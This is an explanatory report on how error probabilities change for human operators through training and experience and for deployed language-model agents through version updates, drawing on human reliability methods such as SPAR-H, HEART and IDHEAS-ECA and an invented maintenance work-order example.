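# Experience, training and version updates: how error rates change in human operators and in deployed AI models

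## Error probabilities, operators and model versions

A person's or machine's error rate at a task is the share of attempts that fail. Safety engineers estimate error rates for the people who run nuclear plants and other hazardous installations, and use them to calculate how often to expect an accident. Each rate describes one person or machine during one period, and both can change. Operators gain experience, go through training and lose skills they don't practise. A language model, an AI system that reads and produces text, usually stays the same until a new version replaces it, and its errors can change that day. Anyone using last year's error rate therefore needs to know how the operator or model has changed since.

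### A running example

In an invented example, a large industrial site issues 500 maintenance work orders a day. Each order lists what a technician must repair and which safety isolations to put in place first, such as locking valves shut or opening circuit breakers, to keep energy and fluid out of the equipment during the work. The planner who writes the order occasionally leaves out an isolation, so a checker reads every order for omissions before the job starts. At first, trained operators do the checking. Later, the site gives the job to a language-model agent, which is a model with software that lets it look up drawings and send orders back to the planner.

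A failure occurs when the checker passes an order that is missing an isolation. Wrongly returning a complete order wastes time but does not count as a failure here.

Suppose that 2% of the orders, ten a day, lack an isolation. The checker can miss an omission only in those ten. Reliability engineers call each occasion on which a person or system must perform a task a demand, so under this definition of failure the site has ten demands a day. A week without a known miss covers 3,500 orders but only about 70 demands, so it is weaker evidence than 3,500 successes would be. The checker's own records also don't show missed omissions, so somebody else has to find them.

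### From an error probability to a risk estimate

Slides on human reliability from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) break risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A probabilistic risk assessment answers them with a model of accident sequences. The analyst starts from an event that disturbs normal operation, lists the equipment and people that would have to fail before harm followed, and gives each failure a probability. The items that the analyst does not break down further are called basic events. They include equipment failures, such as a pump that fails to start, and human failure events. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives the example of a crew that does not restore a system after maintenance, leaving it unavailable when it is needed.

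If the checker misses 1 omission in 100, ten defective work orders a day produce 0.1 misses a day, or about 36 a year. If the technician, who should test for pressure or voltage before starting, also overlooks the omission in 1 of every 50 such cases, work on live equipment happens about 0.7 times a year. Doubling the checker's error probability doubles that figure. The 1 in 100 is a probability, or chance per demand, while the 36 a year is a frequency, or number of events per unit of time. The NRC warns that people tend to treat "probability" and "frequency" as synonyms.

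Multiplying the two error probabilities is valid only if the technician's lapses are independent of the checker's. A technician who trusts the checker may test less carefully, which makes the true probability higher than the product.

The 1 in 100 figure would come from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at defined tasks, for use in a risk model. Analysts use data, models or expert judgement to estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails a given task on one occasion. The definition excludes sabotage.

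*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains one such method, which the NRC's risk analysts use. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis in SPAR-H covers all mental work, from interpreting a confusing plant state to deciding to act, so checking a work order is largely diagnosis. For a simple action, such as turning a dial, the analyst starts with an error probability of 0.001.

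The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower a human error probability. In SPAR-H, these are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating corresponds to a multiplier. Analysts move a factor away from its nominal level only when they have enough information and judge that it drives performance in the case at hand. They also correct for dependence between one human failure and the next.

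The NRC's newer method, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020), has 20 factors. It lists training separately from familiarity with the scenario, so an analyst can account for a well-trained crew facing a situation it has never met. (The NRC's formal edition, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, followed in 2022.) The method also separates errors of thought or execution, with probability Pc, from running out of time, with probability Pt. The overall human error probability is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). A checker with a Pc of 0.01 and a 0.02 chance of not reaching an order before the job starts would fail on about 3% of demands.

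These numbers are for a typical operator. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to estimate diagnosis time for the average operator, because individuals vary so much.

### The mix of cases

The probability of failure on demand is a close counterpart in software engineering to the human error probability. Standards apply it to systems such as nuclear reactor protection. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, given a particular operational profile, which is the mix of cases met in real use and their frequencies.

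Its effect is easy to calculate. If cases of type i make up a share w_i of the demands, and the checker fails on them with probability p_i, the overall error probability is the weighted sum

p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + …

Suppose 90% of defective orders are for routine jobs, on which the checker misses 0.5% of omissions, and 10% are for unusual jobs, on which it misses 5.5%. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055, or 1%. If unusual jobs rise to 30% of defective orders during a plant overhaul, the overall miss rate doubles to 2%, even though the checker's miss rate on each type of job is unchanged.

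A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models, and its mix of questions may differ from the mix of tasks at the site. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore do not treat a benchmark score as a reliability figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise notes that pre-deployment test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

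Once p is known, it gives the chance of a clean record. If p is 0.01 and there are 300 demands in a month, the chance of a month without a miss is 0.99 to the power of 300, about 5%. This assumes that the demands are independent and p is constant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify independence by limiting their method to models that start every task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. Whether p is constant depends on what can change inside the checker.

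### What training sets and use leaves alone

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that record those strengths. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each error less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good outputs, alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specification.

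Unlike training, use does not change the model's weights. When the agent checks a work order, the computer only reads them. By contrast, a human operator who misses an omission on Monday and hears about it on Tuesday checks slightly differently by Wednesday.

Developers could in principle keep training a model on the cases it handles. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give three reasons why organisations mostly do not: weight updates need training infrastructure, they can damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), and each one requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, regard the last reason as decisive. A released model's benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and any external sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once those weights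 change.

Liu and colleagues propose a way round the problem for models whose weights the developer has rounded to a coarse grid. Their method stores new knowledge in the gaps between grid values, so rounding the weights again restores the released file bit for bit. The model in service still computes a different function from the released one, and they do not claim that the old validation carries over to it. Proof that the original file is recoverable would help the site in the example after a bad update, but it would not show how many omissions the altered model misses.

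A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same input, because the software normally picks each piece of text with some randomness. The model may catch an omission on one reading and miss it on the next, although the probability of a miss can stay constant.

### Version, scaffold and serving stack

A version is one fixed set of model weights, and a version update replaces it with another. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers usually update models centrally at intervals of weeks to months, not after each conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier and that an updated version gets a new identifier. Some of its older models also have a shorter alias that points to the most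 recent dated snapshot, so a customer who uses the alias lets Anthropic decide when to switch versions.

The system that checks the orders includes a scaffold and a serving stack as well as the model version. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and program code that turns a model into a working agent. On the invented site, it includes the instruction that explains what counts as an isolation, the tool that fetches the drawings and the code that determines when the check is finished. The serving stack is the hardware, software and settings through which a provider runs the model. The site's engineers may write the scaffold, but they often cannot see the serving stack.

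Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) says that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that two products can run on the same model and feel completely different to use, because the software around the model is designed differently. An error rate measured on the site's agent therefore applies to a particular combination of model version, scaffold and serving stack, and a supplier who quotes only the version has not fully described what was tested.

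### A slope and a staircase

In the simplest picture of the two checkers, the operator's error rate falls gradually with experience, while the model's stays constant as long as one version is in service and changes abruptly at each update. The figures below are invented. The operator's error rate starts at 4%, and the part above a floor of 0.8% halves every three months. The site updates its model in months 5 and 10.

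| Month | Operator: omissions missed | Agent: omissions missed | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.0% | A |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.0% | A |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.0% | B |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.0% | B |
| 12 | 1.0% | 1.5% | C |

The agent's error probability rises at the last version change. This can happen because developers train a version for many purposes, and the isolations on one industrial site are unlikely to be among them. The rise also affects all 500 orders at once, because a single version reads them all. Operators learn at different speeds, and one operator's bad week affects only that person's share of the orders.

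The operator's error figures go out of date gradually, while the agent's go out of date when its version changes. A figure for the operator from month 6 is somewhat out of date by month 9 and probably overestimates the error rate. The agent's figure from month 6 is as accurate in month 9 as when the site measured it, but by month 12 it describes a version no longer in service. Averaging the agent's records from months 9 and 12 would give about 1.25%, which is not the error rate of either B or C.

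Both curves are too simple. SPAR-H separates low from nominal experience at six months, but Whaley and colleagues say that analysts should not treat this as a firm rule, because five months of intensive training on an activity may prepare an operator better than years in which training was rare. They count the time since training as well as its amount, so error rates can rise when practice stops. Even highly trained people make errors, so the rate does not fall to zero. Performance also varies within a day. It typically drops after about half an hour of continuous monitoring, and people used to night shifts still think less well in the early morning, which matters for anyone who has many similar work orders to read.

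A model's measured error rate can also change between version updates, because the scaffold, the serving stack or the mix of work orders can change while the weights stay the same. An agent may also have a memory store, where it saves notes, examples or procedures to read in later tasks. Tablan and colleagues ran agents with frozen weights through the same set of simulated banking tasks four times. The success rate rose over the rounds when the agents had a memory store and got feedback after each task, but stayed flat without a memory store.

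## How human reliability methods credit training and experience

In the invented example, the share of omissions the operator missed fell smoothly from 4% to 1% over a year. Risk analysts almost never have such a curve for a real operator, because serious mistakes are rare and few people do any one job. They take a general error probability for the kind of task and adjust it for training and experience, using numbers from a published method. The four methods below make this adjustment differently. For a beginner, some leave the error probability unchanged, while others multiply it by as much as ten.

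### THERP: experience as protection against stress

The oldest of the four is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Parts of it appeared in the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and Swain and Guttmann published the full handbook in 1983. The analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a meter or selecting a valve, and looks up each step's error probability in the handbook's tables. The listed probability for a step in a short written procedure is 0.001.

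THERP has no separate multiplier for experience. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes a THERP table with one set of stress multipliers for skilled workers and another for novices. The two sets are the same at very low stress. Under heavy stress, the multiplier reaches 5 for a skilled worker and 10 for a novice, which raises the error probability for the procedure step to 0.005 and 0.01 respectively. By these multipliers, a new checker at the invented site would be about as reliable as a veteran in a quiet week, but twice as likely to make an error during a plant overhaul with hundreds of orders waiting.

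### SPAR-H: three levels

A THERP analysis takes considerable training and time, which led to a series of simpler methods. SPAR-H, first released in 1995 under another name, replaced THERP's long catalogue of steps with two kinds of activity, diagnosis and action. For diagnosis, the analyst starts from an error probability of 0.01, THERP's median figure for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. For action, the analyst starts from 0.001, which is in line with older estimates for slips such as operating the wrong switch.

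The analyst then places the operator's experience and training at one of three levels. The multipliers come from the 2005 version of the method, and the descriptions from Whaley and colleagues.

| Level | Description | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than six months of relevant experience or training | × 10 | × 3 |
| Nominal | More than six months | × 1 | × 1 |
| High | Extensive experience, "a demonstrated master" | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

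One rating covers both experience and training, so an analyst may rate even a veteran operator low if their training did not cover the situation or if the training simulator responds differently from the real plant.

In the running example, finding the missing isolation is diagnosis and returning the order to the planner is action. A checker can fail at either, so the overall probability is D + A − D × A, where D and A are the two adjusted probabilities. With ten defective orders a day and every other factor at its nominal level, SPAR-H gives these results:

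| Checker | Diagnosis | Action | Chance of a miss | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.003 | 10.3% | 375 |
| Nominal | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 40 |
| Expert | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.55% | 20 |

Nearly all the benefit comes at the boundary between low and nominal, where the estimate falls by a factor of nine. Mastery may take another ten years and only halves the estimate. SPAR-H therefore also represents the operator's skill as a series of steps, although there is no reason to expect real skill to jump. The six-month boundary is not a firm rule, but the method has no multiplier between 10 and 1. For a checker with five months of mixed training, the analyst must choose between 10.3% and 1.1%, and that choice may matter more than any other in the analysis.

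Multipliers for different factors combine by multiplication, which can produce impossible results. Suppose a novice has to diagnose a fault under extreme stress (× 5) with a poor procedure (× 5). The combined multiplier is 10 × 5 × 5, or 250, and 250 × 0.01 is 2.5, which cannot be a probability. In such cases the analyst uses a corrected formula,

HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where HEP is the human error probability, N is the starting value and M the combined multiplier. The novice's error probability comes out at 0.72. A nominal operator under the same conditions has a probability of 0.25, so the novice is now about three times as likely to fail, compared with ten times under good conditions. The gap narrows simply because no probability can exceed 1.

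There is also a suggested lower limit of 0.00001 on the probability of a single human error. Whaley and colleagues justify it by citing the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties, about one in a million per hour. Once an estimated error probability is that small, the chance that the operator collapses matters as much as the chance of a mistake, and the multipliers don't account for collapse.

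### HEART: conditions that raise the error rate

Williams first proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, and analysts have since applied it in healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering as well as nuclear power. The analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a base error rate, and then works through a list of error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, E. The analyst judges what proportion of the full effect is present, P, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the base rate by

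(E − 1)P + 1

If the condition is absent, P is 0 and the base rate does not change. If it is fully present, the base rate is multiplied by E.

Three conditions on Williams's list concern what the operator has learned. Inexperience, such as that of a newly qualified operator, has a maximum multiplier of 3. Having to unlearn one technique and apply another with an opposing philosophy has a maximum of 6. Unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare or new has a maximum of 17, the highest on the list. Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed all 38 original conditions in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* and changed six multipliers, but not these three.

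Suppose a new checker handles an order for an unusual job during the overhaul. A base rate of 0.01 allows a comparison with SPAR-H. The analyst judges that half of the inexperience effect applies, so the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 2. For unfamiliarity, the analyst chooses a proportion of 0.2, so the multiplier is (17 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 4.2. The estimated chance of a miss is 0.01 × 2 × 4.2, or 8.4%. A colleague who sets the unfamiliarity proportion at 0.4 gets 14.8% for the same case. Analysts choose these proportions by judgement, and nothing in the formula limits how far two analysts may differ.

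The unlearning condition can raise an experienced operator's estimated error rate. The site might reverse its convention, so that an order now lists the valves that may stay open instead of those to lock shut. An analyst might assign 60% of the unlearning effect to a veteran who has read thousands of orders under the old convention, which gives a multiplier of 4 and an error rate of 4%. A new checker who never learned the old convention gets only the inexperience multiplier of 2, and an error rate of 2%. SPAR-H has no separate entry for this problem, so an analyst would have to notice it and lower the veteran's training level.

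None of HEART's conditions can lower the estimate below the base rate, because E is always greater than 1. Expertise affects the estimate mainly through the choice of task type, since some types describe highly practised work and others unfamiliar work. An analyst who picks an unfamiliar task type and then adds the unfamiliarity multiplier counts the same weakness twice.

### IDHEAS-ECA: gaps in training

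In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst asks which mental functions a task requires, such as detecting information or understanding it, and estimates a failure probability for each. Three factors set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 factors, including training, modify it through weights. The NRC's 2022 edition gives the formula

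P = P_base × [1 + (w_1 − 1) + (w_2 − 1) + …] / R

Each weight w is the error rate with a given problem divided by the error rate without it. R allows for the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it in time, and it is 1 unless the analyst has a specific reason to raise it. Analysts add these weights but multiply SPAR-H's multipliers together, so several moderate problems raise the estimate more slowly here than in SPAR-H.

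The training factor is a list of possible shortfalls. These are some of the weights for detection and understanding:

| Shortfall in training | Detection | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher training only every 6 to 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| More than four years between refreshers | 5 | 10 |
| No hands-on practice | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Too little training, no qualification exam | 1.8 | 3 |
| Newly qualified operator | 3 | 3 |
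| Poor knowledge of information sources and their limits | 14 | – |
| No training to seek confirmation before dismissing critical data | – | 10 |
| Stops collecting data too early, through poor training on how systems fail | – | 15 |

Specific gaps in knowledge carry much larger weights than general inexperience. An operator with ten years of service who never learned when a drawing is unreliable gets a higher weight for detection than a newcomer who has learned this. SPAR-H also lets analysts mark down poor training, but its scale is based mainly on time in the job.

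Suppose two checkers each receive an order for an unusual job that they have trained on but seldom see. The base probabilities for such scenarios are 0.001 for detection and 0.01 for understanding, if the other two base factors cause no difficulty. One checker is adequately trained and fails on about 1.1% of these orders. The other is newly qualified with no hands-on practice, which raises the bracket in the formula to 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the chance of failure to 3.8%. Multiplying the two weights would give a factor of 4.5.

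The structure of the task can matter more than either checker's training. No alarm signals a missing isolation, so the checker has to search for it. If the analyst scores this as a detection task without obvious cues, its complexity alone adds a base probability of 0.05, which raises the trained checker's chance of failure to 6% and the new checker's to 21%.

Adequate training has a weight of 1, the lowest possible, so unusually good training helps only by removing a penalty elsewhere. For example, a course on a rare scenario may allow the analyst to move it from "unfamiliar" to "trained on but infrequently performed", which reduces the base error probability for understanding from 0.1 to 0.01, but only for that scenario. The method also has penalties for old habits. The base error probability is 0.1 when an operator has to break away from an automatic, trained sequence of actions, compared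 with a minimum of 0.0001 for simple actions in familiar conditions.

### Where the numbers come from

Boring and Blackman wrote their history of the SPAR-H multipliers because the method's documentation did not explain them. The 1995 version of SPAR-H rated experience and training separately. An inexperienced operator had a multiplier of 10 with poor training and 1 with good training, while an experienced operator had 5 with poor training and 0.5 with good training. All four numbers derive from THERP's stress table. The 10 and the 5 are the multipliers for novice and skilled workers under heavy stress, and the 0.5 reflects that skilled workers in that table make half as many errors as novices.

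This origin gives weak support for a general penalty. THERP's factor of 10 applies to a novice under heavy stress, relative to ordinary conditions, but a SPAR-H analyst applies the 10 to a novice even without stress and multiplies again if there is stress. At the same level of stress, THERP's novices are only about twice as error-prone as its skilled workers. Boring and Blackman's comparison lists a THERP factor of 2 beside SPAR-H's 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. The action penalty was also 10 until the developers used expert judgement to lower it, as part of a revision meant to reduce overly pessimistic values and strengthen effects they had undercounted.

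THERP and SPAR-H give the same error probability, 0.5, for a novice making a diagnosis under extreme stress. THERP doubles the skilled operator's probability of 0.25, while SPAR-H multiplies 0.01 by 10 and by 5. For the skilled operator under the same stress, SPAR-H gives only 0.05, a fifth of THERP's figure. Compared with THERP, SPAR-H therefore assigns higher error probabilities to novices who are not under stress and lower ones to skilled operators under extreme stress.

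The credits for good conditions have less behind them than the penalties. THERP offered no ready way to credit factors that improve performance, so from 1999 the SPAR-H developers set multipliers below 1 by expert judgement. Boring and Blackman say plainly that these have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data. The credit for high experience is a partial exception, since the 0.5 was already in the 1995 version. But THERP's factor of two compares skilled workers with novices, while SPAR-H uses it to compare experts with nominal operators, and the authors' table for the 2005 version gives no THERP source for it. (The same table prints 0.05 as an expert's error probability for diagnosis. This must be a misprint, because 0.01 × 0.5 is 0.005.)

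HEART is based on a wider search of the literature. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and kept 180 that had at least ten participants per condition, a sample representative of working people, and usable error counts. They then looked at how the results for each condition clustered and estimated the worst case, which again required judgement. They kept a multiplier if new studies supported it or if no new evidence challenged it, so an unchanged multiplier may not have been confirmed by new studies.

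Their review also reports that error rates at three in the morning are about 2.4 times those at four in the afternoon, a larger difference than SPAR-H allows between a nominal operator and a master. On tasks of detection, recall and recognition, errors rise by about 16% with each decade of age, and the review cites research in which long experience did not broadly protect air traffic controllers from this decline. Over twenty years of service, errors on these tasks would therefore rise by about a third, offsetting part of the benefit of experience.

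HEART and IDHEAS-ECA both have a factor of 3 for inexperience, but the two figures are probably not independent. The NRC's entry describes "a newly qualified tradesman, but not an 'expert'", which is HEART's own example, and its entry on unlearning also follows HEART's wording. The NRC draws most of its weights from a database of human error studies, but it uses placeholders where the evidence is thin. The placeholder is 1.1 where research shows an adverse effect without measuring it, and 1.2 where measurements exist but nobody could convert them into error rates. The weight for refresher training at intervals of 6 to 12 months is 1.2, so it may be a placeholder.

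### What simulators can test

The multipliers can be checked in training simulators, where crews face emergencies that almost never occur in a real plant. In 2020, Xing and colleagues said they would update IDHEAS-ECA's error probabilities with simulator data from the United States and other countries. Bell and Williams cite an international study that compared several methods' predictions with how simulator crews performed when a steam generator tube ruptured. From this and other validation work, they conclude that HEART's estimates broadly agree with known data.

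Such comparisons test the estimate for a whole action, which may look right even if the experience multiplier is too high and the stress multiplier too low. A direct test of the experience multiplier would give the same scenario to people who differ only in experience.

That test is feasible for SPAR-H's penalty for novices. If novices err 10% of the time and nominal operators 1%, a hundred attempts by each group would produce about ten errors and one, which is usually enough to show a difference. The credit for experts has the weakest basis and is also much harder to test. If nominal operators err 1% of the time and experts 0.5%, even a thousand attempts by each group would produce about ten errors and five, and chance alone could easily cause that gap.

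### When caution misleads

Boring and Blackman defend the credits as deliberately conservative. The developers kept the reductions small so that analysts would not assume too much benefit from good conditions. This is a reasonable policy in a risk assessment. If a master checker misses 0.2% of omissions and the analyst uses 0.55%, the plant is safer than the analyst estimates.

The defence doesn't automatically extend to the penalties. A high penalty for novices is cautious when an analyst estimates the risk of a novice's shift, but not when a manager uses it to predict how much a training course will achieve, because moving from low to nominal then appears to remove about 90% of the errors. If the true difference is a factor of three, the course removes only two thirds of them, and the manager may have cut another safeguard because of the larger figure.

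The same problem arises when a site uses SPAR-H to decide whether an AI agent should replace an operator. Suppose tests show that the agent misses 0.4% of omissions. It seems better than the expert if the site relies on the estimate of 0.55%, but it makes twice as many errors as the expert, whose true rate is 0.2%. Overestimating human error provides a safety margin only while the human stays in the job. To decide whether to replace its checkers, the site needs to measure their error rate on the same orders.

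Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may not act independently, that their effects may not multiply, and that the method does not guarantee valid error probabilities. They advise analysts to compare the results with the plant's history and with other analyses.

### A model in the operator's place

In SPAR-H, analysts who lack the information to rate a factor choose "insufficient information", which has the same multiplier as nominal, 1. This is sensible when rating a human operator's experience, because most licensed operators are near the nominal level. Choosing it for the agent's experience would give the language model an error probability of 0.01, but that figure comes from estimates for control-room staff with half an hour to diagnose a fault and is irrelevant to the model.

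Credit for months of service does not carry over to a model either. Whaley and colleagues explain the low rating by what a newcomer lacks: deep knowledge, practice in the task and exposure to abnormal conditions. An operator gains these by working, but a model with fixed weights and no memory store does not. The site does learn the model's error rate more precisely over time. In six months the agent meets about 1,800 defective orders, and if somebody audits them, the site can easily tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 10%. A multiplier that falls after six months would treat this better estimate as a lower error rate.

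IDHEAS-ECA raises the weight for understanding from 1 to 10 when more than four years pass between refreshers, because people lose skills they seldom use. The model's stored parameters do not fade this way, so applying the penalty would raise its estimated error rate tenfold even though the model had not changed. But over four years, staff renumber valves, replace equipment and rewrite isolation rules, and a model that learned the older conventions may follow them. This resembles SPAR-H's case of training that does not match the plant, which can justify a low rating however recent the training was. The model's rating should therefore depend on how much the site has changed since training, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that.

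Familiarity with the scenario transfers best, because separate error probabilities for familiar and unfamiliar jobs fit easily into the weighted sum for the mix of cases. Deciding which jobs are familiar is harder. For an operator, the site can check the training records to see which scenarios the course covered. For a model, the site usually doesn't know what the training text contained, and a description of an isolation procedure in that text is not the same as practice in checking one. The site would have to test the model on old orders of each type with known omissions and count how many of them it misses.

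HEART's unlearning condition may apply especially strongly to a model with fixed weights and no saved notes. If the site's convention reverses the one that dominated the model's training, the scaffold can include an instruction to follow the local rule. A veteran operator given the same instruction makes mistakes for a few weeks and then adapts, but the model starts each order with the old habit and depends on the instruction every time.

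## How operator skill grows, fades and is renewed

Human reliability methods place an operator at one of a few fixed levels of experience. Psychologists have measured how people move between such levels, usually by timing them as they repeat a task many times, and how much skill they lose when they stop practising. Regulators of reactors and aircraft take a cruder approach and limit how long an operator may go without practice or a test.

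### Two laws of practice

In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom compared practice data from tasks as different as rolling cigars and reading upside-down text. They argued that the time people need for a task falls with practice according to a power law:

T = A + B × (N + E)^(−α)

T is the time for one attempt and N is the number of attempts so far. E represents experience gained before the measurements began, A is the fastest time the person could ever reach, B scales the time that practice can save, and α sets the speed of learning. The main rival is an exponential law:

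T = A + B × e^(−αN)

Under the exponential law, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, but under the power law that fraction shrinks with each attempt. People therefore keep improving for longer under the power law, but more and more slowly.

The invented work-order checker's excess misses halved every three months, which is an exponential law. The table compares that curve with a power law that has the same starting point, floor (0.8%) and value at month 3. The power law's formula is 0.8 + 3.2 / (1 + t/3), where t is time in months.

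| Month | Exponential law: omissions missed | Power law: omissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 24 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The power law and the exponential law agree at month 3, but after two years the power law predicts over 40% more misses. If a site fits a curve to a new checker's first months and extends it to later years, the prediction therefore depends heavily on which formula the site chose.

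Both laws describe speed. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that researchers have no comparable law for accuracy. People can also trade speed for accuracy and vice versa. A checker who reads orders faster each month may be learning or may be taking less care, and the only way to tell is to count the omissions the checker misses. The shapes in the table come from research on speed because nothing better exists for errors.

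### Smooth averages, uneven people

Newell and Rosenbloom worked largely with averages. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort analysed 7,910 individual learning series from 475 people. The exponential law fitted better than the power law in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

The bias arises because people learn at different rates. Suppose each person follows an exponential curve. The fast learners soon have little left to gain, so the later part of the average curve mostly reflects the slow ones and flattens more gradually than a typical individual's curve. Averaging exponential learners whose monthly learning rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one third produces exactly the power law in the table. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gives a general proof that averaging can yield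 power laws in this way.

Averaging across a group can also hide sudden improvements by individuals. For example, sixteen new checkers might each miss 4% of omissions until they find a better way to read the drawings, and 1% from then on. If eight find it in the first three months, four in the next three, then two, then one, the group's average miss rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, 1.75%, 1.4% and 1.2%. This looks like gradual learning, even though each checker who improved did so all at once.

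Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for such jumps in 25,280 individual learning curves from an online brain-training service. Each curve contained 500 scores on one of four short tasks, such as judging whether a symbol matches the previous one. The average curve for each task fitted a single power law almost perfectly. They then allowed each person's curve to consist of several power laws joined end to end. One smooth curve was the best fit for between 14% and 22% of people, depending on the task, according to *Power Steps to Perfection*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study.

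Donner and Hardy's procedure wrongly split 18% of simulated curves that had no jump, so some of the apparent jumps in the real curves must be false. But it split roughly 80% of the real curves, so most of the jumps are probably real. They appear to be small, because a single power law already explained 86% of the variation in scores, after an allowance for measurement noise, and the extra pieces raised this only to 91%.

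At 78% of the jumps, performance first dropped. In more than 80% of cases, the new curve overtook the old one within 50 further exercises. Donner and Hardy interpret this as people abandoning a familiar strategy for one that is clumsy at first but better in the long run. They did not observe the strategies directly, and they acknowledge that forgetting may explain some of the drops.

Anglim (2011), however, found that although people changed strategy abruptly, their completion times rarely showed meaningful breaks, because a new strategy took several trials to speed them up and times varied a lot from trial to trial anyway. *Refining the Law of Practice*, which corrects for some formulas being flexible enough to fit almost any data, favours a delayed exponential law in a clear majority of experimental paradigms. Under that law, improvement starts slowly and then follows the exponential pattern.

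A smooth curve approximates an individual checker's skill fairly well, but it can be wrong at any particular moment. A supervisor who measures someone's miss rate just after a change of method may mistake a temporary drop in performance for a lasting decline.

### Students and licensed operators on one simulator

Reactor operators don't repeat a task 500 times in a few months, so the best evidence on how experience affects their performance comes from simulators. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (2022), Park, Boring and colleagues compared 20 professional operators from Korean nuclear plants with 20 nuclear engineering students. Both groups used the Rancor Microworld, a simplified reactor simulator that one person runs, mostly with a mouse. Each participant completed three normal scenarios, such as a start-up, and three with a fault,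 such as a failed pump. The researchers counted any departure from the written procedure as an error, such as skipping a task or choosing the wrong control.

The operators made 0.006 errors per task and the students 0.009 (p = 0.046). The students erred about 1.5 times as often, whereas SPAR-H multiplies a novice's error probability by 3 for actions and by 10 for diagnosis. The students also reported a heavier workload. Error rates hardly differed between normal and fault scenarios, and the gap between students and operators was no wider during faults. THERP would predict a wider gap under stress, but a simulated fault on a laptop probably causes little stress.

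This is only a partial test of the multipliers. The students were in the last years of a nuclear engineering degree and had taken a course in simulator operation, so they were hardly beginners. Each had about three hours of training on Rancor, compared with two for the operators. More importantly, Rancor leaves out many of the tasks where experience might help. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 types of task that researchers score in full-size control-room simulators, and Rancor can reproduce 12 of them. The missing tasks include diagnosing a fault and predicting how the plant will behave, so the ratio of 1.5 is evidence about SPAR-H's factor of 3 but has little bearing on its factor of 10.

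Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation of Students’ Learning Effects*, followed 16 students through four sessions on Rancor, about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each. They compared the students with the operators from the earlier experiment, who had taken part only once.

| Group | Errors per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Students, session 1 | 0.0236 | 9.2 |
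| Students, session 2 | 0.0125 | 8.2 |
| Students, session 3 | 0.0075 | 7.8 |
| Students, session 4 | 0.0067 | 6.5 |
| Operators | 0.0059 | 4.8 |

The students began with four times the operators' error rate and ended within about 15% of it. They also became faster, but were still clearly slower than the operators at the end. From the second session on, the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equality, because there were only 16 students and their error rate in session 2 was still twice the operators' rate.

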